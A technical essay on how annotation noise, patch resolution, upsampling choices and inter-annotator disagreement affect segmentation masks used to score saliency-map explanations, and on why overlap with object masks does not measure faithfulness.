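Small objects score lower on Mask IoU because their outlines are long relative to their area. Their scores on the two measures are almost the same because a strip about 16 pixels wide covers the whole object. For large objects, the strip leaves out the interior, where the two datasets agree.

This accounts for the gap between the two measures, but not for why large objects have a lower Boundary IoU than small ones. If annotators misplaced every outline by the same number of pixels, the score would barely change with size, as the squares show. The large objects' Boundary IoU of 0.632 corresponds to a square drawn about 3.6 pixels too small, while the small objects' 0.768 corresponds to 2 pixels at most. COCO's outlines therefore seem to be less accurate, in pixels, on large objects. Cheng and colleagues argued that the distance between two annotators' outlines doesn't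 depend on the size of the object, since people can zoom in while drawing. That may hold for careful annotators, but a hurried one spreads 25 clicks around a bus much as they would around a cup. Large objects also have more things in front of them, and annotators who disagree about whether to include those things can draw outlines far more than 4 pixels apart.

Boundary scores also vary with object shape. Kimhi and colleagues report that between 61% and 74% of masks fell below a Boundary IoU of 0.75 in jointed or spindly categories such as people and bicycles, compared with less than 19% in the compact categories they list.

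These averages include only pairs with an IoU of at least 0.50, so they leave out the worst matches. When Kimhi and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.30 in a smaller sample, the mean Boundary IoU fell from 0.729 to 0.709. LVIS also covers only selected categories in each image, and 62% of the COCO masks in that sample had no LVIS mask to compare with. Counting each of those as a perfect match with itself would have raised the mean from 0.709 to 0.889. A figure near 0.89 for COCO's contours may therefore include masks that were compared only with themselves.

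LVIS masks are imperfect too. When Gupta and colleagues ran most of their annotation process twice on 5,000 images, the two sets of masks had a mean IoU of 0.85. That average isn't directly comparable to 0.823, because LVIS contains more small objects than COCO, which lowers it. Still, a good part of the disagreement between COCO and LVIS would probably remain even if COCO's annotators had been as careful as LVIS's.

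Kimhi and colleagues also damaged masks on purpose and trained detectors on them. Training on undamaged masks gave a Boundary AP of 17.10%. Shrinking all the masks cut it to 8.59%, and enlarging them all cut it to 8.63%. Choosing between shrinking and enlarging at random for each mask left it at 15.29%. Pasquero and Zimmermann had found the same pattern in 2023: detectors trained on masks with mixed errors did better than detectors trained on masks with a constant one. Both results fit the idea that models copy systematic errors but not random ones. (The choice of reference can even reverse a ranking, as Kimhi and colleagues also found.)

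### How precisely people can draw

Some uncertainty about an outline comes from the photograph itself. Zimmermann, Szeto and Ratle (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty in Polygon Annotation*, tried to measure it by having several annotators at Sama outline the same 24 COCO objects. They chose mostly unobstructed objects without holes, wrote separate instructions for each, and required outlines with no error. Annotators could zoom in but not enhance the image. After reviewing their work with a reviewer, the annotators drew every outline again.

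To compare the annotators' outlines, the researchers computed a consensus outline. For every point in the image, they averaged the distances to each annotator's outline, counting distances as negative on one side and positive on the other, and drew the consensus where the average was zero. The annotators' outlines lay an average of 0.522 pixels from the consensus before the review and 0.407 pixels after it, a statistically significant improvement.

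An error of half a pixel on every side would give a 32-pixel square an IoU of 0.94. The larger gap of 2 to 4 pixels between COCO and LVIS suggests that haste and loose instructions explain more of COCO's coarseness than blurry photographs do. But the study covers only 24 easy objects, and the researchers note that their method tends to underestimate distances. The annotators' outlines would also match if they all made the same mistake, such as taking a car's shadow for its tyre. The review may have made shared mistakes more likely, since it taught the annotators one reviewer's reading of the image.

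The average hides large local differences. Even after the review, the outlines diverged where contrast was low and the contour curved sharply, such as around a person's head. Such places may have no single correct outline.

### The map is coarser than the mask

The drawing error in a mask is small compared with the coarseness of many saliency maps. For example, a vision transformer might divide a 224 × 224 image, with a 112-pixel square at its centre, into 16-pixel patches. The square starts 56 pixels, or three and a half patches, from each edge of the image, so each of its sides runs through the middle of a row or column of patches. Thirty-six patches lie wholly inside the square, 24 along the sides lie half inside, and the four at the corners lie a quarter inside.

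Suppose the map can only mark each patch as object or background. The best choice is to mark the first 60 patches and leave out the corners:

IoU = (36 × 256 + 24 × 128) / (112² + 24 × 128) = 12,288 / 15,616 = 0.79

Even with no annotation error, a perfect patch-level map loses 21 IoU points on this square. If an annotator draws the square 2 pixels too small on each side, the loss is 7 points. The patch loss depends on how the square lines up with the patch grid. If the square were 8 pixels higher and 8 further left, it would fill exactly 49 patches and the IoU would be 1.

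Including the background in the average hides part of the loss. The background IoU in this example is 0.91, so the two-class mIoU is 0.85. Boundary IoU makes the loss look larger. On a 224 × 224 image, the strips it compares are only 6 pixels wide (2% of the diagonal), while the sides of the patch map lie 8 pixels outside the square, so the strips don't overlap along the sides and the score is close to zero.

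Some networks give even coarser maps. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tested Grad-CAM, an explanation method that weights a network's late feature maps by their gradients, on three networks whose last map is only 7 × 7. Each cell then covers 32 × 32 pixels, and the best such map of the centred square has an IoU of 0.73. The paper warns that Grad-CAM does well in the pointing game partly because a coarse blob lands on a large central object. Heatmaps computed pixel by pixel can also be blocky. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), such heatmaps from a vision transformer often looked uniform within each 16-pixel patch.

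Researchers have measured the limit on real masks by shrinking the reference masks to the patch grid, enlarging them again and scoring the result as if it were a prediction. Stojnić, Kalantidis and colleagues (2025), in *LPOSS*, did this on eight benchmarks with 16-pixel patches. The mean mIoU was 85.2%, with a range from 73.6% on Cityscapes to 92.8% on a version of Pascal VOC without the background class. The mean Boundary IoU was 69.5%. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2016) had run the same test on Pascal VOC photographs with several patch sizes:

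| Patch size in pixels | Highest possible mIoU |
|---|---|
| 4 | 98.5% |
| 8 | 96.4% |
| 16 | 92.8% |
| 32 | 86.1% |
| 64 | 73.3% |

The row for 16 pixels is often the wrong one for a transformer with 16-pixel patches, because evaluators often shrink the photograph first. If a photograph 500 pixels wide is shrunk to 224 pixels, each patch covers about 36 pixels of the original in width, and the limit is closer to the 86.1% in the next row. But shrinking the photograph also makes drawing errors smaller, so a 2-pixel slip in the original becomes less than 1 pixel.

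Poor object recognition can hold a method back more than these limits do. The best method in Stojnić and colleagues' main comparison averaged 42.1% across the eight benchmarks, less than half of the limit. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* likewise concluded that recognising objects, not resolution, was the bottleneck for the networks of its day. Recognition is easier in tests with a single named object, so scores are higher and the grid accounts for more of the remaining gap.

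### What upsampling changes

The limit of 0.79 applies when every patch is either on or off. But a saliency map has graded values, and evaluators usually enlarge it by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values between the centres of neighbouring patches and can recover much of the lost detail.

If each patch's value equals the share of it that the centred square covers (1 in the interior, 0.5 along the sides and 0.25 at the corners), the interpolated values pass through 0.5 exactly where the true sides lie. A threshold of 0.5 then restores the square with rounded corners, and the IoU rises to 0.97. But many evaluations threshold the map at its mean, which is 0.25 here. This moves the sides 8 pixels outward, and the IoU falls back to 0.80. The grid therefore lowers the IoU by less than the annotator's 2-pixel error does at the 0.5 threshold, but by nearly three times as much as that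 error at the mean. Real maps may do worse than either, because a patch's importance need not match the share of it that the object fills.

Kubaty, Blazhko and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass*, show how much these details matter in practice. They took one trained model that matches phrases to image regions, left its weights alone, and changed only how they turned its patches into a full-size map of Pascal VOC images:

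| Way of producing the full-size map | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Upsampling as released with the model | 61.19% |
| Same, with the grid correctly aligned | 63.67% |
| Bilinear interpolation of the patch features | 63.43% |
| Each patch's features copied to its pixels | 63.88% |
| Features computed at every pixel | 66.56% |

Aligning the grid raised the score by about 2.5 points, while smooth interpolation did no better than plain blocks. The last row is the paper's own method, SeeFine, which slides the patch window across the image one pixel at a time so every pixel gets its own features. It took 1.25 seconds per image, against about 0.02 for the others. The scores span more than 5 points, even though what the model has learned is the same in every row. Two papers that upsample differently could easily report a gap of this size and attribute it to their explanation methods.

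Other techniques sharpen a map using edges from the photograph. Stojnić and colleagues spread labels between neighbouring pixels of similar colour, which raised their average Boundary IoU from 30.3% to 32.1%. *AnyUp* (2025) presents a trained upsampler that takes sharp edges from the original image, and claims in a caption that the output is sometimes better than the ground truth, using a tower as the example.

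This clearly helps segmentation, where the aim is to find the tower, but it is a problem for an explanation. The upsampler would draw a crisp edge around the tower whether or not the model had relied on that edge, and the localisation score would rise either way. SeeFine avoids this problem because its extra detail comes from running the model's own weights at more positions. However, Kubaty and colleagues caution that their experiments on sharing information between those positions do not establish that the explanations are more faithful.

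## How far annotators disagree, and what their agreement can tell us

Annotators given one easy object and detailed instructions can trace outlines that differ by about half a pixel, but most projects leave them more to decide. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) tested a model that finds and outlines everything in an image that fits a short phrase. They had three people annotate the same phrases in the same images. The annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a vehicle was a Jeep, how many houses or pieces of broccoli a photograph showed, and where the borders were. The phrase can also be unclear, since "mirror" may or may not include the frame.

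### Four kinds of disagreement

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| Is the thing there? | Whether the vehicle is a Jeep |
| What counts as part of it? | The frame of a mirror, the hole in a mug's handle |
| How many are there? | One large rock or several small ones |
| Where does the edge run? | A careful outline or a hurried one |

All four came up in *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen, 2026), in which volunteers were asked to outline "objects of interest" in underwater photographs of rocks, mugs, plastic sea creatures and other things. The 104 volunteers who completed the task worked on five scenes, each photographed in clear, cloudy and very cloudy water.

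Even in clear water, 12 of 79 people outlined the LEGO baseboard under the objects, and one outlined only the largest rock. Many included a crab or shell in the outline of the rock it was stuck to. People differed on whether to include the hole in a mug's handle. About a third traced the outlines meticulously. The researchers deliberately did not list the objects to look for, so some of this variation comes from the instructions. They call outlining the baseboard "arguably reasonable", although it counts as an error against their reference masks.

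A low IoU can result from annotators disagreeing about what to include or from inaccurate tracing, and the score alone doesn't show which. Suppose a square mirror is 100 pixels wide, including a frame 10 pixels thick. One annotator includes the frame and another outlines only the glass, so their IoU is 80² / 100² = 0.64. An annotator who meant to include the frame but drew every side 10 pixels too far in would produce the same mask as the one who outlined only the glass. More careful tracing would fix that error, but the disagreement about the frame needs a clearer instruction.

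### Pairwise IoU

The simplest way to measure human agreement is to treat one annotator's mask as the prediction and score it against another's as the reference. With more than two annotators, researchers usually compute the IoU or Dice score for every pair and average the results.

In *RipBench*, Dumitriu, Ralhan and colleagues (2026) used pairwise IoU to isolate disagreement about edges. They studied rip currents, strong flows of water away from a beach that fade into the water around them. Two experts first judged independently whether a rip current was visible in a pilot set of video frames. They reached 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The experts then settled the doubtful cases by discussion.

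Later, each expert redrew 200 frames that the other had annotated, without seeing the existing masks. This gave 600 pairs of masks with a median IoU of 0.770. The IoU was at least 0.5 for 97.5% of the pairs, but at least 0.75 for only 57.3%. If one expert's masks were treated as predictions, more than four in ten would count as errors at the stricter threshold. Dumitriu and colleagues conclude that as the threshold rises, scores increasingly reflect how ambiguous the boundary is instead of how good the model is. The two experts had discussed hard cases and reviewed each other's work, so experts who had not worked together would probably agree less.

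Ambiguous edges explain little of the models' shortfall at the lenient IoU threshold of 0.5. The experts nearly always agreed at that threshold once they knew a rip current was there, but the best model for outlining individual currents had an F2 score of 0.66. (F2 combines precision and recall but penalizes missed objects more than false alarms.)

Large disagreements are more common for skin lesions. Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025), in *IMA++*, gathered masks by 16 annotators, most of them doctors, for close-up photographs of skin. For the 2,394 images with two to five masks each, the median pairwise IoU was 0.750, but the mean was only 0.683. In about one image in ten, the average Dice score was below 0.5. In 23 images, annotators had marked areas that did not overlap, probably because they were looking at different spots rather than disagreeing about the edge of one.

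The drawing tool also affected agreement. Some annotators clicked inside the lesion and let software spread the mask outward over similar pixels. These masks agreed well with one another but poorly with masks from the other two methods, in which annotators traced a polygon by hand or accepted an automatic outline. Some of the apparent disagreement between annotators may therefore come from the tools they used.

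Dropping images on which annotators disagree could change what the test measures. Abhishek and colleagues found lower agreement on malignant lesions than on benign ones, so a test set filtered this way would lose a disproportionate share of the cancers.

The average over pairs also doesn't show who disagrees with whom. The mean is 0.5 if two annotators agree at 0.9 and a third agrees with each of them at 0.3, but also if all three pairs agree at 0.5. In the first case the third annotator may have misread the task, while in the second nobody agrees very well. Abhishek and colleagues point out that medical segmentation lacks a measure of agreement for the whole group.

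### Correcting for chance

Two masks can overlap by chance. Two masks that each cover a random half of an image have an expected IoU of about 1/3, while two that each cover a random tenth have an expected IoU of about 0.05. An IoU of 0.4 is therefore stronger evidence of agreement on a small object than on one that fills half the image.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this kind of coincidence by comparing two rates of disagreement:

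α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement coefficient is 1 when annotators always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. The disagreement expected by chance is how often two labels would differ if someone shuffled all the labels and paired them at random.

Alpha works on lists of labels, so someone first has to decide which masks refer to the same object. *KαLOS*, a procedure that Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, designed for this purpose, has three steps:

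1. Choose a distance between masks, such as 1 − IoU, and a cut-off. To set the cut-off, the procedure compares distances between different annotators' masks of the same image with distances between masks of different images, which can match only by chance. The cut-off is the distance at which a real match and a chance match are equally likely.
2. Match the masks within each image, ignoring pairs beyond the cut-off and preferring pairs with the same class label.
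3. Make a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each object. If an annotator worked on the image but did not mark an object, enter "no object". Then compute alpha for each image and average over images.

Suppose two annotators label the fruit in a photograph. They both mark the same five bananas and three apples, and one of them marks two more bananas that the other leaves out. The table has ten columns and 20 labels: 12 "banana", 6 "apple" and 2 "no object". They disagree on two of the ten objects, so the observed disagreement is 0.2. The expected disagreement is

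1 − (12 × 11 + 6 × 5 + 2 × 1) / (20 × 19) = 0.57

and alpha is 1 − 0.2 / 0.57 = 0.65. By the conventions Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst follow, anything from 0.6 is substantial agreement and anything from 0.8 is nearly perfect.

The procedure counts missed objects as disagreement, which is an advantage over averages that cover only matched masks. But it accounts for how closely the edges match only by checking whether a pair of masks passes the cut-off. If the cut-off corresponds to an IoU of 0.5, a pair at 0.55 counts the same as a pair at 0.99. Researchers who care about edges have to repeat the calculation with stricter cut-offs.

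Applied literally, the formula also gives odd results when an image has only one category. If the eight shared fruits had all been bananas, 18 of the 20 labels would be "banana" and the expected disagreement would fall to 0.19. Alpha would then be −0.06, slightly worse than chance, although the annotators still agreed on eight objects out of ten. The table has a column only for objects that at least one person marked, so it omits the places where both correctly marked nothing. Many of the photographs used to grade saliency maps have a single category, so the plain counts are a useful check on alpha for those images.

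### Combining several masks into one

Researchers often merge several annotators' masks into one reference mask. The easiest method is a majority vote, which keeps each pixel that more than half of the annotators marked. If three annotators each miss a different part of a dog, the merged mask still covers the whole dog, because at least two of them marked each part.

STAPLE (Simultaneous Truth and Performance Level Estimation), which Warfield, Zou and Wells published in 2004, gives more weight to annotators who seem reliable. It starts with a guess at each annotator's sensitivity (the share of true object pixels they mark) and specificity (the share of true background pixels they leave unmarked). It uses these to calculate the probability that each pixel belongs to the object, then uses those probabilities to revise its estimates of each annotator's sensitivity and specificity. It repeats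 both steps until the estimates stabilize.

For example, annotator A might have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, while B and C both have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9. A marks a pixel and the other two don't. If the pixel belongs to the object, the chance of this pattern is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. If it is background, the chance is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.041. With even odds beforehand, the probability that the pixel belongs to the object is

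0.152 / (0.152 + 0.041) = 0.79

STAPLE would include the pixel and a majority vote would leave it out.

However, STAPLE estimates the true mask from the annotators' own masks and then scores each annotator against that estimate, with no outside standard. If B and C always fill in the handles of mugs and A never does, STAPLE will tend to give A a lower reliability score.

Abhishek and colleagues applied both methods to their skin images, and the mean Dice score between the two sets of merged masks was 0.861. The choice of method can therefore change a reference mask noticeably. Of the 2,394 images, 2,130 had only two masks, so there was no third opinion when the annotators disagreed.

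The underwater study had between 11 and 36 annotators for each image and could check their masks unusually well, because the dataset's makers had taken reference masks that people drew on clear images and carried them over to cloudy images of the same scene. In clear water, the pooled masks recovered every object in all five scenes with precise outlines. Counting how many annotators had marked each pixel and applying the best cut-off worked at least as well as using the best single annotator for each image.

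In very cloudy water, nearly all the annotators missed the same objects in the upper half of the picture, where the scene was farther from the camera. A vote cannot restore an object that nobody marked. Without the clear photographs, the annotators' agreement would have looked like good evidence that nothing was there.

The annotators' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, and in the cloudiest images it had essentially no relation to how well an outline matched the reference. People who saw the cloudiest image first reported an average confidence of about 0.55 on it, compared with about 0.3 in the other groups, but they were less accurate than people who had seen clearer images first.

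### SAM 3's human score

Carion and colleagues built human disagreement into the scoring of their benchmark. Its main part, SA-Co/Gold, pairs 15,800 images with short phrases, making about 169,000 combinations. About 84% are negative, meaning the phrase fits nothing in the image, and many of these phrases are chosen to seem plausible. The main score, classification-gated F1 (cgF1), multiplies a score for judging whether the phrase fits anything in the image by a score for outlining what it fits.

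The presence score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which treats each combination as a yes-or-no question. With TP, TN, FP and FN now counting combinations instead of pixels,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It is 1 if every answer is right and about 0 for guessing.

The outline score covers only the combinations in which the thing is present. As in Mask AP, a predicted mask counts as correct if its IoU with the matching reference mask reaches a threshold. The F1 score then applies the Dice formula to counts of objects instead of pixels, pooled over all images. If a picture shows three dogs and two of three predicted masks are good enough, F1 is 4/6 = 0.67. The researchers average this over the same ten thresholds as COCO and call the result pmF1. Finally,

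cgF1 = 100 × pmF1 × MCC

An outline score of 0.70 and a presence score of 0.90 would give a cgF1 of 63.

Every positive phrase had three annotations, so the researchers could measure human agreement in two ways. They could compare two of the three annotators, chosen at random for each phrase, or compare all three pairs and keep the pair that agreed best.

| Comparison | Data | Presence (MCC) | Outlines (pmF1) | cgF1 |
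|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, best pair | Phrases with three annotations | 0.99 | 0.770 | 76.2 |
| Two people, random pair | Phrases with three annotations | 0.87 | 0.634 | 55.5 |
| People, estimate for whole benchmark | All of SA-Co/Gold | 0.94 | 0.770 | 72.8 |
| SAM 3, best of three references | All of SA-Co/Gold | 0.82 | 0.661 | 54.1 |

Keeping the best pair adds about 21 points, partly because at least two of any three people must give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. The best-pair rule therefore almost guarantees a presence score near 1. The researchers found a similar gap on videos, where cgF1 was 73.5 for the best pair and 53.4 for a random pair in one set, and 85.1 and 75.9 in another.

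SAM 3's score of 54.1 comes from a more lenient rule than the 55.5 for random pairs. The researchers compared each of SAM 3's answers with all three annotations and kept the highest score, but they compared each random pair only once. The closeness of the two scores therefore doesn't show that the model is about as good as a person.

Suppose "mirror" has two equally reasonable readings and each annotator picks one at random. A comparison of two annotators scores 1 if they picked the same reading and 0 otherwise.

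- A random pair scores 0.5 on average.
- The best pair among three people always scores 1, because at least two of them must have picked the same reading.
- A fourth person, compared with all three and given the best result, fails only if all three picked the other reading. The chance of that is 1/8, so this person scores 0.875 on average.

A model that behaved exactly like a fourth person would also score 0.875. Compared with the random pair's 0.5, that score would make the model look far better than a human, although it is no better. Comparing SAM 3 with the 55.5 would require scoring it against one randomly chosen annotation per phrase, which would almost certainly lower its score.

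The two figures also cover different data. The 55.5 leaves out negative phrases that have only one annotation, while SAM 3's 54.1 includes them. To estimate how people would do on those phrases, Carion and colleagues collected extra answers for about a thousand combinations in each of the benchmark's seven domains and extrapolated. They use the resulting overall human figure of 72.8, and SAM 3 reached 74% of it. The example suggests that even this comparison slightly understates how close the model comes to human performance, since a fourth person would also fall short of the best pair.

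The annotators worked without seeing SAM 3's output, but they drew their masks with SAM 1, an earlier model that turns clicks into outlines. If two people click on the same dog, SAM 1 will probably give them much the same outline. Their agreement about the edge is then partly SAM 1 agreeing with itself, and this would raise the outline score most at strict thresholds. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst left datasets with automatic proposals out of their analysis of outlines for this reason. Having the same people draw a sample with and without SAM 1 would measure the effect. (References drawn with a SAM model may also favour models with similar habits.)

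### Radiologists and saliency maps

In 2022, researchers made the same comparison between explanations and people using chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew reference masks for ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs. Three other radiologists drew masks of the same findings, and their overlap with the references served as the human score. The researchers ran seven explanation methods on networks trained to recognise the findings.

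Grad-CAM did best overall, but its thresholded maps scored on average 24% lower than the radiologists on IoU and 29% lower on hit rate, the score from the pointing game. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76% on IoU, and the maps did worse on small or irregularly shaped findings. Both the radiologists and the network had help with detecting the findings, since the radiologists knew which ones to look for and the main comparison left out X-rays on which the network had missed the finding.

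The maps scored higher than the radiologists on IoU for two findings. One was consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, and the maps' IoU was 128% higher. IoU cannot exceed 1, so the radiologists' score must have been below 0.44. The radiologists probably disagreed widely about how far the consolidation extended, and a large blob on a map may have covered more of the reference than a careful outline of a different area. On hit rate, the maps did not score significantly higher than the radiologists for any of the ten findings.

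Even so, the human comparison gave the scores a useful scale. The network recognised support devices, such as tubes and wires, very well, but its map for them had an IoU of only 0.16. The researchers could not tell whether the network or the explanation method caused the low score. They released 643 of the masks, and chest X-rays have remained a common test for explanations, as in the 2025 comparison by Geiger and colleagues. But reporting a human score has not become routine. ConceptAttention's 2025 score on ImageNet-Segmentation, for example, has no human score beside it. The 2022 gaps also do not show how newer maps would compare, since all the networks in that study were convolutional, a design older than the transformers behind many current maps.

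### Is human agreement an upper bound?

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst treat agreement between annotators as a measurable ceiling on a model's score, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. The idea has some appeal because a score above 0.90 seems meaningless if people cannot agree beyond 0.90.

Suppose an object covers 1,000 pixels, and two annotators each miss a different 50. Their masks share 900 pixels and together cover all 1,000, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.90. The correct mask shares 950 pixels with either annotator's mask, for an IoU of 0.95. A perfect model would therefore score five points above the human agreement level, because its score is lowered by only one annotator's mistakes instead of two.

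The average agreement between random pairs of annotators is a lower limit on the highest average score a mask can achieve when any of the annotators might have drawn the reference. Each annotator's own mask is a candidate, so the best mask must score at least as well as the annotators' masks score against one another on average.

But the highest-scoring mask need not be the correct one. If both annotators miss the same 50 pixels, they agree perfectly, while the correct mask still scores 0.95. A model that copies their mistake scores 1. If they share s of their 50 missed pixels, their agreement is

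IoU = (900 + s) / (1,000 − s)

| Missed pixels in common | Agreement between annotators | Score of the correct mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The two scores cross at about 26 pixels, so once the annotators share slightly more than half of their errors, they agree with each other more than either agrees with the correct mask. That much overlap is quite plausible when everyone uses a tool that cannot cut holes, follows the same mistaken instruction or looks at the same murky photograph. More annotators would not help, because they would probably make the same mistakes.

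A model can also score above the human level by learning one person's habits. In *SELVAMASK*, Duguay, Baudchon and colleagues (2026) trained a model to outline individual tree crowns in aerial photographs of tropical forest. One expert traced the dataset's crowns, and two other annotators independently traced about 500 crowns in the test areas. The researchers write that their model has effectively reached the "human-consensus ceiling" and that its remaining errors are largely differences of interpretation.

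Their scores for medium-sized crowns (25 to 49 square metres) suggest another explanation. The scores are F1 percentages averaged over ten IoU thresholds.

| Annotator used as reference | Model | Other two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55.2 | 49.1 (B), 35.5 (C) |
| B | 43.6 | 49.2 (A), 40.1 (C) |
| C | 31.6 | 36.8 (A), 39.7 (B) |

The model beats the other two people only when A's masks are the reference. A is probably the expert who traced the training data, so the model may have learned where A tends to draw the boundaries between crowns. The lead over B is about as large as the uncertainty Duguay and colleagues give for the model's score, so it may also be partly due to chance.

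For the smallest crowns, agreement between people was only 13 to 20, and the model scored between 13 and 19. Matching people here is not much of an achievement, since none of the masks agree well. A fairer test of whether a model has reached human level would compare its masks with those of several people whose masks were not used to train it.

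## A mask marks the object, not the evidence the model used

Even if every annotator drew the same flawless outline, the mask would show only where the object is. An explanation method should show what the model relied on, which may be the whole object, a small part of it or something else in the image. Overlap with the mask therefore measures an explanation's plausibility, and measures its faithfulness only when the model relied on the object.

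### A cow recognised by its pasture

Suppose nearly every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass. A classifier can do well on this set by predicting "cow" whenever a photograph contains grass. In one photograph, the cow fills 30 of 100 pixels, grass fills 50 and sky fills 20. The table compares the classifier that relies on grass with one that relies on the cow.

| Classifier relies on | Map highlights | Faithful? | IoU with the cow's mask | Confidence after erasing the highlighted pixels |
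|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | Cow | Yes | 1 | Falls |
| Grass | Grass | Yes | 0 | Falls |
| Grass | Cow | No | 1 | Stays the same |
| Cow | Grass | No | 0 | Stays the same |

One faithful map and one unfaithful map both have an IoU of 1, so IoU alone cannot distinguish them. For the pasture classifier, IoU ranks the maps in the wrong order. The map that would alert a user to the problem scores 0, while the map of the cow scores 1 and would lead the user to believe that the classifier will also recognise a cow on a beach.

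Real classifiers are rarely this consistent. Suppose one relies on the cow in 80 photographs out of 100 and on the pasture in the other 20. The pointing game checks whether the map's highest point lies on the object. A perfectly faithful method would score 0.80, while a method that found the largest animal without using the classifier would score 1.

### Changing the score by changing the model

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, tested how much the score depends on the model. They used the radiologists' masks from the 2022 comparison of saliency maps with people. They trained a convolutional network to recognise lung conditions in chest X-rays and explained it with Grad-CAM. Then they fine-tuned the network with an extra penalty:

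loss = classification error + α × (map − mask)²

The penalty rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, then sums the squared differences between the map and the mask over all pixels. Training moves the map onto the marked region when it uses the radiologists' mask, and off that region when it uses the inverted mask.

| Condition | Version of the network | AUC | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
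| | Tuned towards the masks | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Tuned away from the masks | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (widened central chest) | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Tuned towards the masks | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Tuned away from the masks | 0.87 | 0.00 |

AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. For the second condition, two equally good networks scored 0.93 and 0.00 with the same explanation method. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that such tests mainly measure the model's quality. They argue that the low scores in the 2022 comparison may therefore reflect the networks more than the maps.

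The experiment does not show what the fine-tuning changed. The network may have started to use different parts of the X-ray, in which case the score reflected the evidence the model used. But researchers had shown in 2019 that they could alter a network's maps with little effect on its predictions. If the fine-tuning changed only the map, the score reflected neither the evidence nor the quality of the explanation method. Erasing the highlighted regions and measuring the drop in confidence would help distinguish the two cases.

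"Primarily" also seems too strong given their larger experiment, which combined three types of network with four other explanation methods. They compared the share of the map's total value inside the mask after tuning towards the masks and after tuning away from them. The difference ranged from about zero to 0.17, depending on both the network and the method, so a localisation score describes a model and an explanation method together. The near-zero results all came from layer-wise relevance propagation, for which the fine-tuning worked poorly.

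### When a low score is correct

In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan set up a case in which they knew what the model had learned. They added a small coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. In one training set each digit had its own colour, such as red for 0 and orange for 1, while in the other the colours were random.

Both classifiers were more than 98% accurate on images with matching colours. When the researchers randomised the colours, the accuracy of the classifier trained on matching colours fell to 46.1%, which confirmed that it relied heavily on the square. Its saliency map peaked on the square in 93.7% of images and on the digit in only 4.8%. The explanation method had found the shortcut, but it would seem to have failed if graded against a mask of the digit.

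Bang and colleagues grade models by the overlap between saliency maps and masks, so they have to trust the saliency method. Researchers who use the same overlap to grade saliency methods have to know that the model relies on the object. Without one of these assumptions, a low score could be due to either the model or the saliency method.

In a less controlled example, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, trained a classifier to tell three types of tumour apart in brain scans and compared its saliency maps with tumour masks. They scored each map by dividing the share of its total saliency inside the tumour by the share of the image the tumour fills, so a uniform map scores 1.

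| | Glioma | Meningioma |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the image | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Classifier's F1 score | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Concentration of the map in the tumour (median) | 1.73 | 4.20 |
| Map peaks inside the tumour | 23.6% | 75.1% |

The tumours are similar in size and the classifier recognises both equally well. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the scores differ because of where the evidence lies. A meningioma has sharp edges, and most of what identifies it is inside them. A glioma spreads into the surrounding tissue and causes swelling, and a classifier may use these signs even though the mask excludes them. A map that faithfully showed the evidence used would then score lower on gliomas.

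They write that the difference "must" come from the evidence the classifier uses, but the explanation method may also work less well on diffuse tumours. A glioma's indistinct edge also makes its mask less certain, although that matters less for the position of the peak. Erasing the swelling and leaving the tumour, then doing the reverse, would be a more direct test of what the classifier uses.

The same study has an example of a map that scores fairly well with little input from the classifier. LayerCAM had the best pointing game result of the eight older methods on the brain scans, at 30.7%. The researchers then replaced the weights of the classifier's final layer with random numbers, so that it could no longer tell tumours apart. LayerCAM's maps barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between old and new. For HiResCAM, which scored 25.4% in the pointing game, the correlation was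 0.27. By localisation LayerCAM is the better of the two, although its maps depend much less on what the classifier learned to distinguish. (LayerCAM was at some disadvantage here, because the researchers ran every older method on the network's deepest layer and LayerCAM was made to exploit shallower ones.)

### Good masks from poor explanations

Some researchers use saliency maps as rough masks for training segmentation models, which saves them from drawing outlines. These maps have to cover the whole object. In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad point out that a faithful map may be useless for this purpose, for example when a classifier recognises a bird by its belly alone and the map highlights only the belly. A map that covers the whole bird may misrepresent the classifier.

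Across nine explanation methods applied to the same classifier, overlap with object masks on Pascal VOC ranged from 0.40 to 0.71. The whole spread comes from the methods because the network stayed the same, whereas the chest X-ray experiment changed the network and kept the method fixed. The overlap scores still don't identify the most faithful method, since a map restricted to the bird's belly would rank near the bottom even if the classifier used only the belly.

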